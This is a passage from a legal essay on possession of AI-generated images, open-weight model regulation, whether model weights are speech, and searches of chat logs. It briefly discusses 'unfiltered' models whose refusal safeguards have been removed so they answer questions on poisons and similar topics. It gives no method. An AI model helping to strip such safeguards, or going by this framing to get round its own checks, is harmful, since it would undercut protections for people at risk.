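In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. The user had told the minor that he made them by prompting Stable Diffusion, an image model that people can run on their own computers. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices under a warrant. They allege that he had installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop, with extra components that let it produce sexual images. The Independent reports that investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them showing child sexual abuse. The government concedes that the images in the charges do not depict a real child.

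Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen and possessing them. He asked the trial court to dismiss the possession charge, claiming a right under *Stanley* to possess and produce obscene material at home. The judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge but kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal.

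Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the judges' full reasoning. The government first argued that Anderegg's conduct involved interstate commerce, because his computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, and that *Stanley* therefore did not apply. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The statute mentions commerce to give Congress the power to legislate, but the conduct it punished here was still possession at home. This reasoning matters to anyone who runs software locally, because almost everything on a home computer came from somewhere else.

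The judges also rejected the claim that *Stanley* covers only material about adults. They said that decision depended on the location, "the home", not on what the films showed. They found that the government's remaining arguments repeated those the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The government could have tried to prove a more direct connection between generated images and abuse, but it offered no new support for one. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

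Judges Lee and Kolar were uneasy about the result. In a separate opinion by Lee, they wrote that the courts would benefit from the Supreme Court's guidance if a suitable case arose. Generated images have become almost impossible to tell from photographs, as two justices predicted in 2002. Lee also raised a problem the government had not mentioned. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones as training data. That would bring back the concern about victims in *Osborne* and be a reason to object to certain models themselves, not only to the pictures people make with them.

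Outside commentators also want the Supreme Court to step in. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the justices of 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images on today's scale, and that the Court should at least reconsider its reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also thinks the Court needs to clarify the law. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), in *7th circuit affirms first amendment bars criminal count*, predicts that the case will reach the Court. In early September the public docket showed no petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review. The government's 90-day deadline to ask for Supreme Court review fell in late November unless the Court extended it.

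### What the ruling leaves undecided about models

*Anderegg* supports the narrow claim that the government may not punish someone merely for keeping at home an obscene model-generated image that depicts no real child. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it leaves the statute in force for defendants whose circumstances differ.

The judges did not decide whether people have a right to hold or run a model. Anderegg was not charged over his copy of Stable Diffusion, as he might have been under the UK's offence of possessing certain AI tools. The appeal also did not cover his claim that he was entitled to produce the images at home. As things stand, he could go to prison for making a picture on his laptop that he was free to keep there. This seriously limits *Anderegg* as a basis for a right to think with a model, because running a model always produces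 something. Ines does her thinking while she exchanges messages with the model, and the saved log is only a record of it. The production charge does not threaten her, since it covers only obscene depictions of minors, but she cannot cite *Anderegg* as authority for a right to generate text.

The case also concerned images, not instructions for causing mass harm. People fear that generated images will encourage someone to commit a crime or help an abuser groom a child, while instructions for making a poison give someone who already wants to kill the ability to do so. The Supreme Court said that a tendency to encourage crime was not enough to justify a ban, but it was not considering material that teaches a skill the reader lacks.

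### Ines's logs, an unfiltered model and a file of attack plans

A law that made it a crime for Ines to keep her logs would almost certainly fail. The logs aren't obscene, so they don't fall under that exception to the First Amendment and she doesn't need *Stanley* to defend them. But she has more reason to fear that officials will read the logs than that they will ban them, and *Stanley* is less useful against that. Marshall described the defendant as claiming freedom from "state inquiry into the contents of his library", which is an argument against scanning everyone's devices. However, the majority reversed the conviction because Georgia had made private possession of obscene material a crime, and did not rule on the search. Three justices would have reversed it because the agents had a warrant for gambling records and took films instead. Neither ground would stop police who had a valid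 warrant for the logs.

An unfiltered model, meaning one whose safeguards somebody has removed, is harder to classify because it has features of both a book and equipment. Like a chemistry book, it contains general knowledge that most people use innocently, and if judges saw it that way, *Stanley* would give its owner a good argument. But a model also answers follow-up questions, finds the mistake in a failed attempt and, with the right software, carries out tasks on a computer. If judges saw it as equipment, they could group it with the firearms in the footnote. *Stanley* also does not settle the separate dispute over whether weights count as speech at all. Even a court that accepted the comparison with a book could find compelling reasons for a ban if there were strong evidence that such models help people to kill on a large scale.

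The poisoner's file has the weakest claim to protection. In *Free Speech Coalition* the Court rejected the possibility of a crime at "some indefinite future time" as a reason to ban speech, but a plan that names a place, a method and a date is much more closely connected to a crime than a picture is. A law against possessing such a plan with intent to carry it out might well survive, but one that banned possessing the same text for any reason would also catch novelists and researchers, and would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

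Prosecutors may not need a possession law. If the poisoner has begun to buy ingredients, they can charge him with an attempt and use the file to show what the ingredients were for. *Stanley* prevents a state from making it a crime to keep certain things at home, but prosecutors can still use those things as evidence of another crime. If he has the file but has taken no step towards carrying out the plan, prosecuting him comes much closer to punishing him for his thoughts.

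### Blitz's core and periphery

Marc Blitz has tried to develop a fuller right from these cases. His *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind* (2010) asked whether officials may restrict technology that people use to change how they think, such as neurofeedback devices or psychiatric drugs taken to overcome shyness or improve concentration. He argued that the power to reshape one's own thinking by biological means is one form of a more general power that the Constitution's "freedom of mind" gives individuals. His argument restates the access limb of cognitive liberty as American constitutional law.

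In the later *Cognitive Enhancement and American Constitutional Law* (2021), Blitz gives two reasons why judges might resist. The first is that a drug's safety risks, which a government may regulate, are hard to separate from the freedom to shape one's mind, which it may not regulate. The second is that courts respect tradition, and American law has long treated drugs differently from books even when they have similar effects on the mind.

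The tradition of letting people change their minds by reading and talking supports the freedom to run local language models, which work through text. But protecting safety without limiting liberty is at least as hard with these models as it is with drugs. An explanation of how a toxin affects the body could help a patient understand a warning about her medicine or help a poisoner choose a dose.

Blitz (2021), in *Freedom of Thought and the Structure of American Constitutional Rights*, sets out how such a right might work. He borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, under which a court asks first whether a right covers an activity and then how strongly it protects it. Schauer compared a right to a suit of armour, which may cover the whole body and stop rocks but not artillery. American free speech law already works like this. A government that suppresses a message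 because of its content needs a compelling reason and must restrict speech no more than necessary. It can more easily justify closing a park at ten at night, even if that prevents a protest there.

Blitz expects a right to freedom of thought to have a similar structure. At its core, where the state has no legitimate role, protection would be absolute or nearly so. Forced brain surgery to change someone's thinking would violate it. In the periphery, where one person's freedom burdens others, the right would still give some protection, but public safety could outweigh it.

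Blitz discusses the extended mind and accepts that some thinking outside the head may deserve absolute protection, but he warns against assuming that all of it does. Suppose criminals stop planning by phone and email, which police can monitor under a warrant, and switch to brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a machine. Blitz says we should hesitate before concluding that freedom of thought protects them completely.

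Blitz's warning applies even more clearly to the poisoner, whose typed messages are further from unspoken thought than brain signals are. The danger to the people the poisoner means to kill puts his case in the periphery. A defender could object that the criminals in Blitz's example are communicating with each other, while the poisoner is alone with his software, but that difference doesn't remove the danger.

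Blitz judges restrictions on thinking tools by what the government is trying to do. A restriction usually falls in the periphery if the government aims to protect health or safety and can plausibly explain how the restriction does so. A restriction is unconstitutional if the government aims to control what people think, which *Stanley* forbids, or if the restriction does far more harm to people's autonomy than necessary.

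Under this test, a ban on models that could help someone make a biological weapon would have a legitimate aim, but a ban on models that criticize the president would not. A ban meant to stop lonely people from confiding in machines would be a hard case, because officials could describe it either as protecting mental health or as deciding what kind of inner life people should have.

The limit on unnecessary harm is more useful to Ines than the question of motive, because governments can always claim to be acting for safety and she loses her memory aid whatever their motive. If only very large models gave a poisoner significant help, a law that also took away the small model on her laptop would be hard to defend.

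### Schauer's doubt

It is unclear whether American law needs a separate right to freedom of thought. Blitz reports that Schauer, in a 2020 work, was sceptical about any "independent principle of freedom of thought". Schauer made an exception for technology that could change people's thoughts or detect them without any outward sign. That exception does not help the owner of a local model, because a typed conversation is an outward sign.

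The cases mostly support Schauer. Marshall wrote about thought in *Stanley*, but the right to receive information and the privacy of the home are enough to explain the result, and the Seventh Circuit read the decision as one about the home. Between 1990 and 2003, the Supreme Court decided three cases about giving antipsychotic drugs to prisoners or defendants against their will. Blitz observes that the majority seemed to avoid discussing freedom of thought in all three, even though the drugs act on the mind. The justices wrote instead about physical side effects, unwanted medical treatment and fair trials. Since they did not rely on freedom of thought in those cases, they are unlikely to do so for the first time in a case about an AI model on a laptop.

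On the other side, the Court said in *Free Speech Coalition* that "the right to think is the beginning of freedom". Blitz also suggests, more modestly, that freedom of thought could be a reason to apply existing rights more strictly. For example, airport staff may scan every passenger for weapons without suspecting anyone, but a scan that revealed passengers' thoughts might require a warrant. By the same reasoning, a judge could demand stronger grounds to let police read Ines's conversations than to let them read her bank statements.

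## Laws restricting model weights and the claim that weights are speech

The right to keep obscene films at home protects someone who already has a copy. Most measures against open-weight models apply earlier, to the developer who publishes the weights or the person who downloads them. Opponents of those measures usually appeal to freedom of speech.

### A US bill against importing Chinese AI

Early in 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. On 29 January Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The bill would ban the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Under its very broad definitions, any software that uses computation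 to "make or aid decisions" counts as AI, so a spreadsheet could qualify.

The bill does not mention downloads, but TechInformed (2025) took it to cover anyone who downloaded R1, and reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Only people who broke the ban wilfully would face criminal penalties, though civil penalties could apply to anyone who broke it. The bill would not make it a crime to possess or run a Chinese model, so someone who downloaded R1 before the ban took effect could go on using it.

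Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill could damage American technical leadership instead of protecting it. wtfvote.us, which tracks bills in Congress, lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

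### The open-weight dispute of 2026

The idea of restricting Chinese models returned in July 2026, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have stopped American companies from using their models without a license, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). This time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the government was complaining about fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, both of which a company could do while keeping its weights secret.

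On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 150 companies eventually signed. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that people defending against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter mentions neither free speech nor private thinking. The users it discusses are mainly startups, hospitals, universities and other organizations that want control of their own data.

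OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei answered in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

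He does support three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

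Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), adding in the headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He considers the complaint about distillation hypocritical, because the leading American companies trained their models on other people's work, and Anthropic paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. He also doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which was still new.

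Both sides have a point about the word "ban". Amodei does not want to prohibit open weights as a category, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic has argued the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Blocking the release of an open-weight model that failed its tests would be a ban on that model. Open-weight models would probably fail more often, because a company can add filters and monitoring to a hosted model but not to a file on someone else's computer.

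No general ban on open weights followed, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. For people with laptops, the important detail in Amodei's proposal is that he welcomes industry proposals to fully exempt models below a capability threshold. Such an exemption would probably cover Ines's 12-billion-parameter model.

### Conditions on release and export controls

In 2024, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have restricted the release of model weights, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required the developer of a very large model to certify that it could reasonably rule out extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping users make biological weapons that cause mass casualties. A developer who couldn't do so would have had to prevent users from exploiting those capabilities, which is nearly impossible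 once other people have the weights.

In January 2025, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control but exempted published weights. In May, the Trump administration abandoned the rule. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious example, because a government can inspect shipments of them.

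In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Transformer called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The order worked because Anthropic hosted the models and could switch them off. If the company had published the weights, the same order would have stopped it from offering them but would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

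### The British offence of possessing an image generator

The UK has gone further than the United States by criminalising possession of one kind of AI tool. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence covers electronic information as well as programs, so it can apply to a set of altered weights. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant ever produced an image.

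The offence depends on what someone built or altered the tool to do. A general image model does not qualify merely because it could produce illegal pictures. If it did, many hobbyists would be criminals. The law is therefore narrow and does not affect Ines.

A similar law would be hard to write for the poisoner's model. A legislature could ban models deliberately trained to design poisons, and few people would object. But the usual way to unlock a general model is to remove its tendency to refuse, which makes it more willing to answer questions about poisons, sex, drugs and medicine alike. An offence limited to models adapted for poisoning would therefore miss the poisoner's model, and one broad enough to include it would have to cover every model without safeguards, including copies owned by novelists, nurses and people who dislike being lectured.

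### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the first law of its kind, allows state and local governments to restrict people's ability to own or use "computational resources for lawful purposes" only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts call this demanding test strict scrutiny. The act defines computational resources to include software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, so an open-weight model on a laptop would almost certainly qualify.

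The Act bases this right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. It does not mention thought or invoke a right to privacy. It would help Ines against a Montana law that banned her model, because she owns the laptop and uses it lawfully. Its wording is less useful against a law that required scanning software on every computer, because the Act applies to measures that restrict the use of a computer, and a state could argue that a scanner that only reports does not restrict use.

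The Act has several exceptions:

- Compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances caused by data centres. The list is open-ended, so a court could add the prevention of mass killing.
- The Act protects only lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful.
- It leaves federal law and intellectual property law untouched. It could not protect a Montanan from the Hawley bill.
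- A company or person who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required a means of shutting such systems down.

The Act is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it.

Other states have had less success. New Hampshire's bill came closer to local users' concerns by including the state constitution's right to privacy alongside property and expression, according to NH Liberty's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). The bill was sent for interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that lawmakers in Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) reports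 that by May 2026 a group that opposes state interference in local government had counted a dozen bills in nine states that would limit local regulation of AI, some of them right-to-compute bills.

Advocates sometimes go further than these texts. The campaign site RightToCompute.ai, as quoted in the forum thread *Montana passes Right to Compute act (2025)* (bilsbie, 2026), describes a computer as an extension of the human capacity to think. That is close to premise 3 of the extension argument, but Montana's legislators did not write it into the law. A sceptic in the same thread asks which Montanan had ever got into trouble for something the Act now protects, and suspects that the Act is really meant to help data centres. The question is fair, though people could have asked the same about many rights that legislatures adopted before a threat arrived.

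### Source code as speech

The case for treating weights as speech starts with 1990s disputes over computer code. Programmers write *source code* in languages that other programmers can read. Software then converts it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a machine executes and people rarely read.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption much like a weapon, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the source code or a paper describing the method. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that both were speech and suggested that object code was too. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one, but only on source code. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use it to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government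 argued that it was regulating the program's function rather than its expression, but the majority answered that the code was also meant for people to read.

That opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then settled and let Bernstein publish, as Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Campaigners still cite the case as establishing that code is speech. Rozenshtein thinks its reasoning supports a much weaker claim, that something can be speech even though it is code.

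In a binding opinion, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that by this logic everything is speech. He argued that a padlock isn't speech, even if handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

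A court could accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a law restricting them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had published a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to the source code but upheld an order against distributing it. The court reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films and burdened speech only incidentally. Courts judge such laws by *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a restriction that burdens speech no more than necessary.

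### Whether weights express anything

Weights look more like object code than source code, because nobody writes them and a trained engineer cannot tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numbers. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine and that there is no general right to distribute them. He allows for exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, for example, a court would have to take the protest into account.

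His other exception matters more for local use. A government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because players cannot read its object code, since the ban would keep them from playing it. Restrictions on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to *use* the model. But he adds that most users don't need the weights, because they reach their models through the cloud or run closed ones. This is true of most users, but a minority want the weights so they can keep their conversations off the cloud.

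Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a model's weights, which are data, from the algorithms that use them. Developers select the text that goes into training, and the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling and curating other people's speech is expressive. He argues that converting the text into numbers should not remove the protection, because almost all electronic speech, including a song on a CD, has to be decoded before anyone can read or hear it. Paradis adds that a model trained only on transcripts from Fox News would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, so weights can carry a point of view.

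The comparison with a CD shows that unreadable data can be speech, but it is less convincing as an account of what weights are. A model produces different text for each user, including claims its developers have never considered and would reject, whereas a CD always plays the song the musicians intended listeners to hear. Paradis admits that models abstract from their sources much more than a recording does, but finds nothing in the case law that makes this difference decisive.

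In Paradis's view, weights represent speech and deserve strict scrutiny, while algorithms are instructions that the government may regulate more easily. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), which Alex Mark and Aaron Scher wrote to help legislators restrict dangerous AI without losing in court, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms for training and running models, because people write, read and discuss them. They do not expect it to protect weights.

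Someone like Ines needs both a file of weights and a program such as llama.cpp to run a model on her laptop. On Mark and Scher's view, the program's source code has the better claim to protection as speech, and the state could restrict the file. On Paradis's view, the file has the better claim, and the state could more easily restrict the program. Either restriction would leave her without a working model if it took effect before she had both.

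Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics may find it untenable to separate a language model's function from its expression, since its function is to produce language. This seems to be the best reason for caution in treating weights like an ordinary machine. A government that banned a model because it criticized officials would be suppressing ideas, whether or not the numbers in the file are speech. Even scholars who deny that weights are generally expressive accept that such a law would be unconstitutional.

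So the dispute matters mainly for laws meant to prevent danger. Courts would usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws if weights are speech, and intermediate scrutiny or less if they are tools. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, since Paradis himself notes that the government sometimes wins under strict scrutiny in national security cases. Good evidence that a particular model helped people make biological weapons would strongly support restricting it under either test, but a ban on all Chinese models would be hard to justify as narrow.

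### Licensing before publication

American courts are especially reluctant to allow *prior restraints*, which stop speech before anyone hears it. If weights are speech, requiring permission to release them could be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher write that courts nearly always reject outright orders not to publish, but they expect courts to accept a licensing procedure with proper safeguards, so they think a system for approving models would probably survive. A system for classifying AI research as secret would face the harsher test applied to outright orders, under which the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

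Ben Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for a legislature, because a court could strike down a system without them if it later decided that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court described the traditional protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court said that the board had to decide quickly and that, to forbid a film, it had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect the film. If the same rules applied to weights, an agency could not leave an application unanswered or reject a model without giving reasons a judge could check.

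Thezvi reports in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that, before the June withdrawals, the White House ordered Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. He thought that requiring permission for highly capable models could be right if the government did it well, but complained that it had prepared no orderly process. An improvised system is especially dangerous for open weights, because a small developer without lawyers may decide not to publish at all, while a company that gets permission late can still start selling access to a hosted model.

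### Whether a model's answers are speech

A law could also regulate what models say. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

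The ruling was preliminary and binds no other court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. Later cases have addressed the question indirectly. In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit protected the possession of model-generated images because the defendant kept them at home, a reason that does not depend on who or what made them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains how California's disclosure rules for AI developers have become another early test. That dispute concerns what companies must disclose about their models, not the output users receive.

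Peter Salib, another law professor, has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech. With Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, he defended California's SB 1047 in the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing about, and can name Paul as the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI would disagree. They argue that an opinion nobody holds is not a communication from one person to another. They prefer to see a model as a tool for composing and refining human expression. The First Amendment protects such tools, but less strongly than it protects speech itself.

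In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas regardless of their source and to judge them for themselves. He adds that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. The Supreme Court's decision in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports his argument about readers. Congress had told the Post Office to hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court struck down the law because it burdened Americans who wanted to read the material, even though foreign governments have no First Amendment rights.

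Mark and Scher are not convinced that having an audience is enough, since people can hear a tree fall without the tree having spoken. They expect courts to protect text that people deliberately create with a model, because it is an amplified form of human speech, but not to recognize the model as a speaker. This reasoning would cover an essay the columnist drafts with her laptop, but it applies less clearly to an answer she only reads, since she did not choose its words and may think it is wrong.

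Barthold's approach seems better for that case. A reader can learn from a reply, or find an argument in it that she has to answer, even if nobody meant it. The tree is a poor comparison because a falling tree does not produce sentences. Still, a right to receive information does not guarantee every means of receiving it, and the government could restrict a model because of what it enables people to do, without objecting to any idea in its answers.

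*Lamont* would also give Americans an argument against a ban on downloading Chinese models. Masnick compares such proposals to the campaign against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or leave the American market, relying on the danger that China would collect data about Americans. A model that runs offline sends no data to China, so the government would need another justification, such as dangerous capabilities or hidden flaws in the weights.

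### Publishers, readers and people who think in private

Most First Amendment cases are about people who want to communicate with other people, so developers can use them more easily than Ines can. Here are the claims each might bring against the four measures.

| What the state does | Developer's claim | Claim of a reader like Ines | What that leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts the release of weights | Strong if the law targets ideas or readable code, uncertain if it targets dangerous capabilities | She loses answers she wanted to read | Her wish to get them in private |
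| Punishes possession or running | Indirect, since the law shrinks the audience | She loses answers, and a means of writing | Her reliance on the model as a memory aid |
| Scans everyone's devices | None, unless it deters people from using the model | Fear of the scanner deters her from asking | The privacy of what she types anyway |
| Searches one suspect's device | None | Weak, if the police have a valid warrant | Whatever she has already typed |

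The reader's claim may fail if another source offers the same material. When judges review a law that is not aimed at ideas, they often ask whether people have other ways to say or receive the same thing. Suppose Congress banned capable models on home computers but let companies offer the same models online. A user could ask a hosted model the same questions and get much the same answers, so a court might find that the user had lost little as a reader, despite losing the privacy and control of running the model locally.

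Her conversations also fit poorly into the roles that free speech law recognizes. When she asks why she fell out with her brother, the model finds an entry she wrote years ago and suggests an interpretation. She is reading her own words, chosen by a program, and the ideas from outside may be the least important part of the exchange. She also has no audience for what she types. A court would surely protect her from a law against writing a diary, but neither the developer's arguments about curating training data nor the reader's arguments about hearing from others explain why the exchange matters to her.

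These limits are a reason not to rest the extension argument on speech law, but they also mean that Ines doesn't have to prove premise 3. She can object to a possession ban as a reader and a writer without claiming that the laptop is part of her mind. That objection doesn't give her special protection for the way she depends on the laptop. A judge who applied intermediate scrutiny would consider the burden on her speech, and might treat the loss of her memory aid as a matter for disability law.

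The poisoner can make the same claims as a reader, up to a point. The First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime, and courts have let the government punish people who spread instructions for making drugs or committing murder for hire. But the developer of a general model did not supply instructions to help the poisoner in particular, and the poisoner has not passed them on to anyone. To act before he bought any ingredients, a legislature would have to restrict the model for what it can do. Against that kind of restriction, the developer's claim is most uncertain and Ines's is easiest to override.

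The largest gap in the speech argument concerns scanning. People can argue that surveillance deters them from reading and writing, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court refused to hear such a claim from people who objected to the army's monitoring of political activity. It held that they had to show some specific present or threatened harm, and that feeling deterred by the existence of a surveillance programme was not enough. A required scanner on Ines's own laptop would affect her more directly than the army's monitoring affected them, so she might get further. But her complaint would be that the state is reading her journals, and in American law that is mainly a question about searches.

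## Searches of devices and the encryption precedents

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. Ines's laptop sits in her house and holds her papers, so police normally need a warrant to read her conversations. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. Ines does not have to argue that the laptop is part of her mind. Her protection would be weaker if she had used a hosted model, although the Supreme Court narrowed the difference in June 2026.

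### Heat cameras, phones and sniffer dogs

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had searched a man's house in Oregon when they pointed a thermal imager at it from outside, looking for the heat of lamps used to grow cannabis. The imager showed only that parts of the house were unusually warm. Under the ruling, the government needs a warrant if it uses technology that is not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in. This applies however little the technology reveals, just as an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has carried out a search. The rule is weakest in its condition about general public use, since anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

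In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, because a phone holds far more than a handbag, which they may search without one. That reasoning applies at least as well to a laptop holding decades of journals.

A law that put scanning software on every computer would seem to plainly violate both rulings, but one line of cases would help the government. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court held that police did not search a car by walking a drug-sniffing dog around it, because the dog reacts only to contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. The government could say the same about a scanner that reports only illegal files. The argument has some force for known images of child abuse. It is much weaker for conversations, because a question about toxins is not contraband, and a scanner would have to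 flag a great deal of lawful text to find someone planning a poisoning. The Court has also been stricter about homes than about cars, holding in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) that officers carried out a search when they brought a drug-sniffing dog onto a man's front porch.

### What people hand to companies

Under the third-party doctrine, people for a long time had little or no constitutional protection for information they gave to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers people dial. Read broadly, the doctrine would leave most emails, and every prompt sent to a hosted model, without Fourth Amendment protection.

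The Supreme Court first limited the third-party doctrine for digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that they needed one because these records reveal so much about a person's life and nobody with a phone can avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), ruling by six votes to three that the government had carried out a search when it obtained a man's phone location data from Google. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, more data on nine of them, and finally three names, including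 Okello Chatrie's. The Court rejected the government's argument that this was not a search because it had looked at only two hours of his movements and he had chosen to turn on Google's Location History.

Two parts of Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion matter for chat logs. *Carpenter* concerned data that a phone generates automatically, but Chatrie had opted in to the service that tracked him. Kagan answered that almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also described Location History as "a personal journal" that users consult and edit, and compared it to the emails, documents and photographs that people consider their own even though Google stores them. This description fits Ines's conversations much better than a list of map coordinates.

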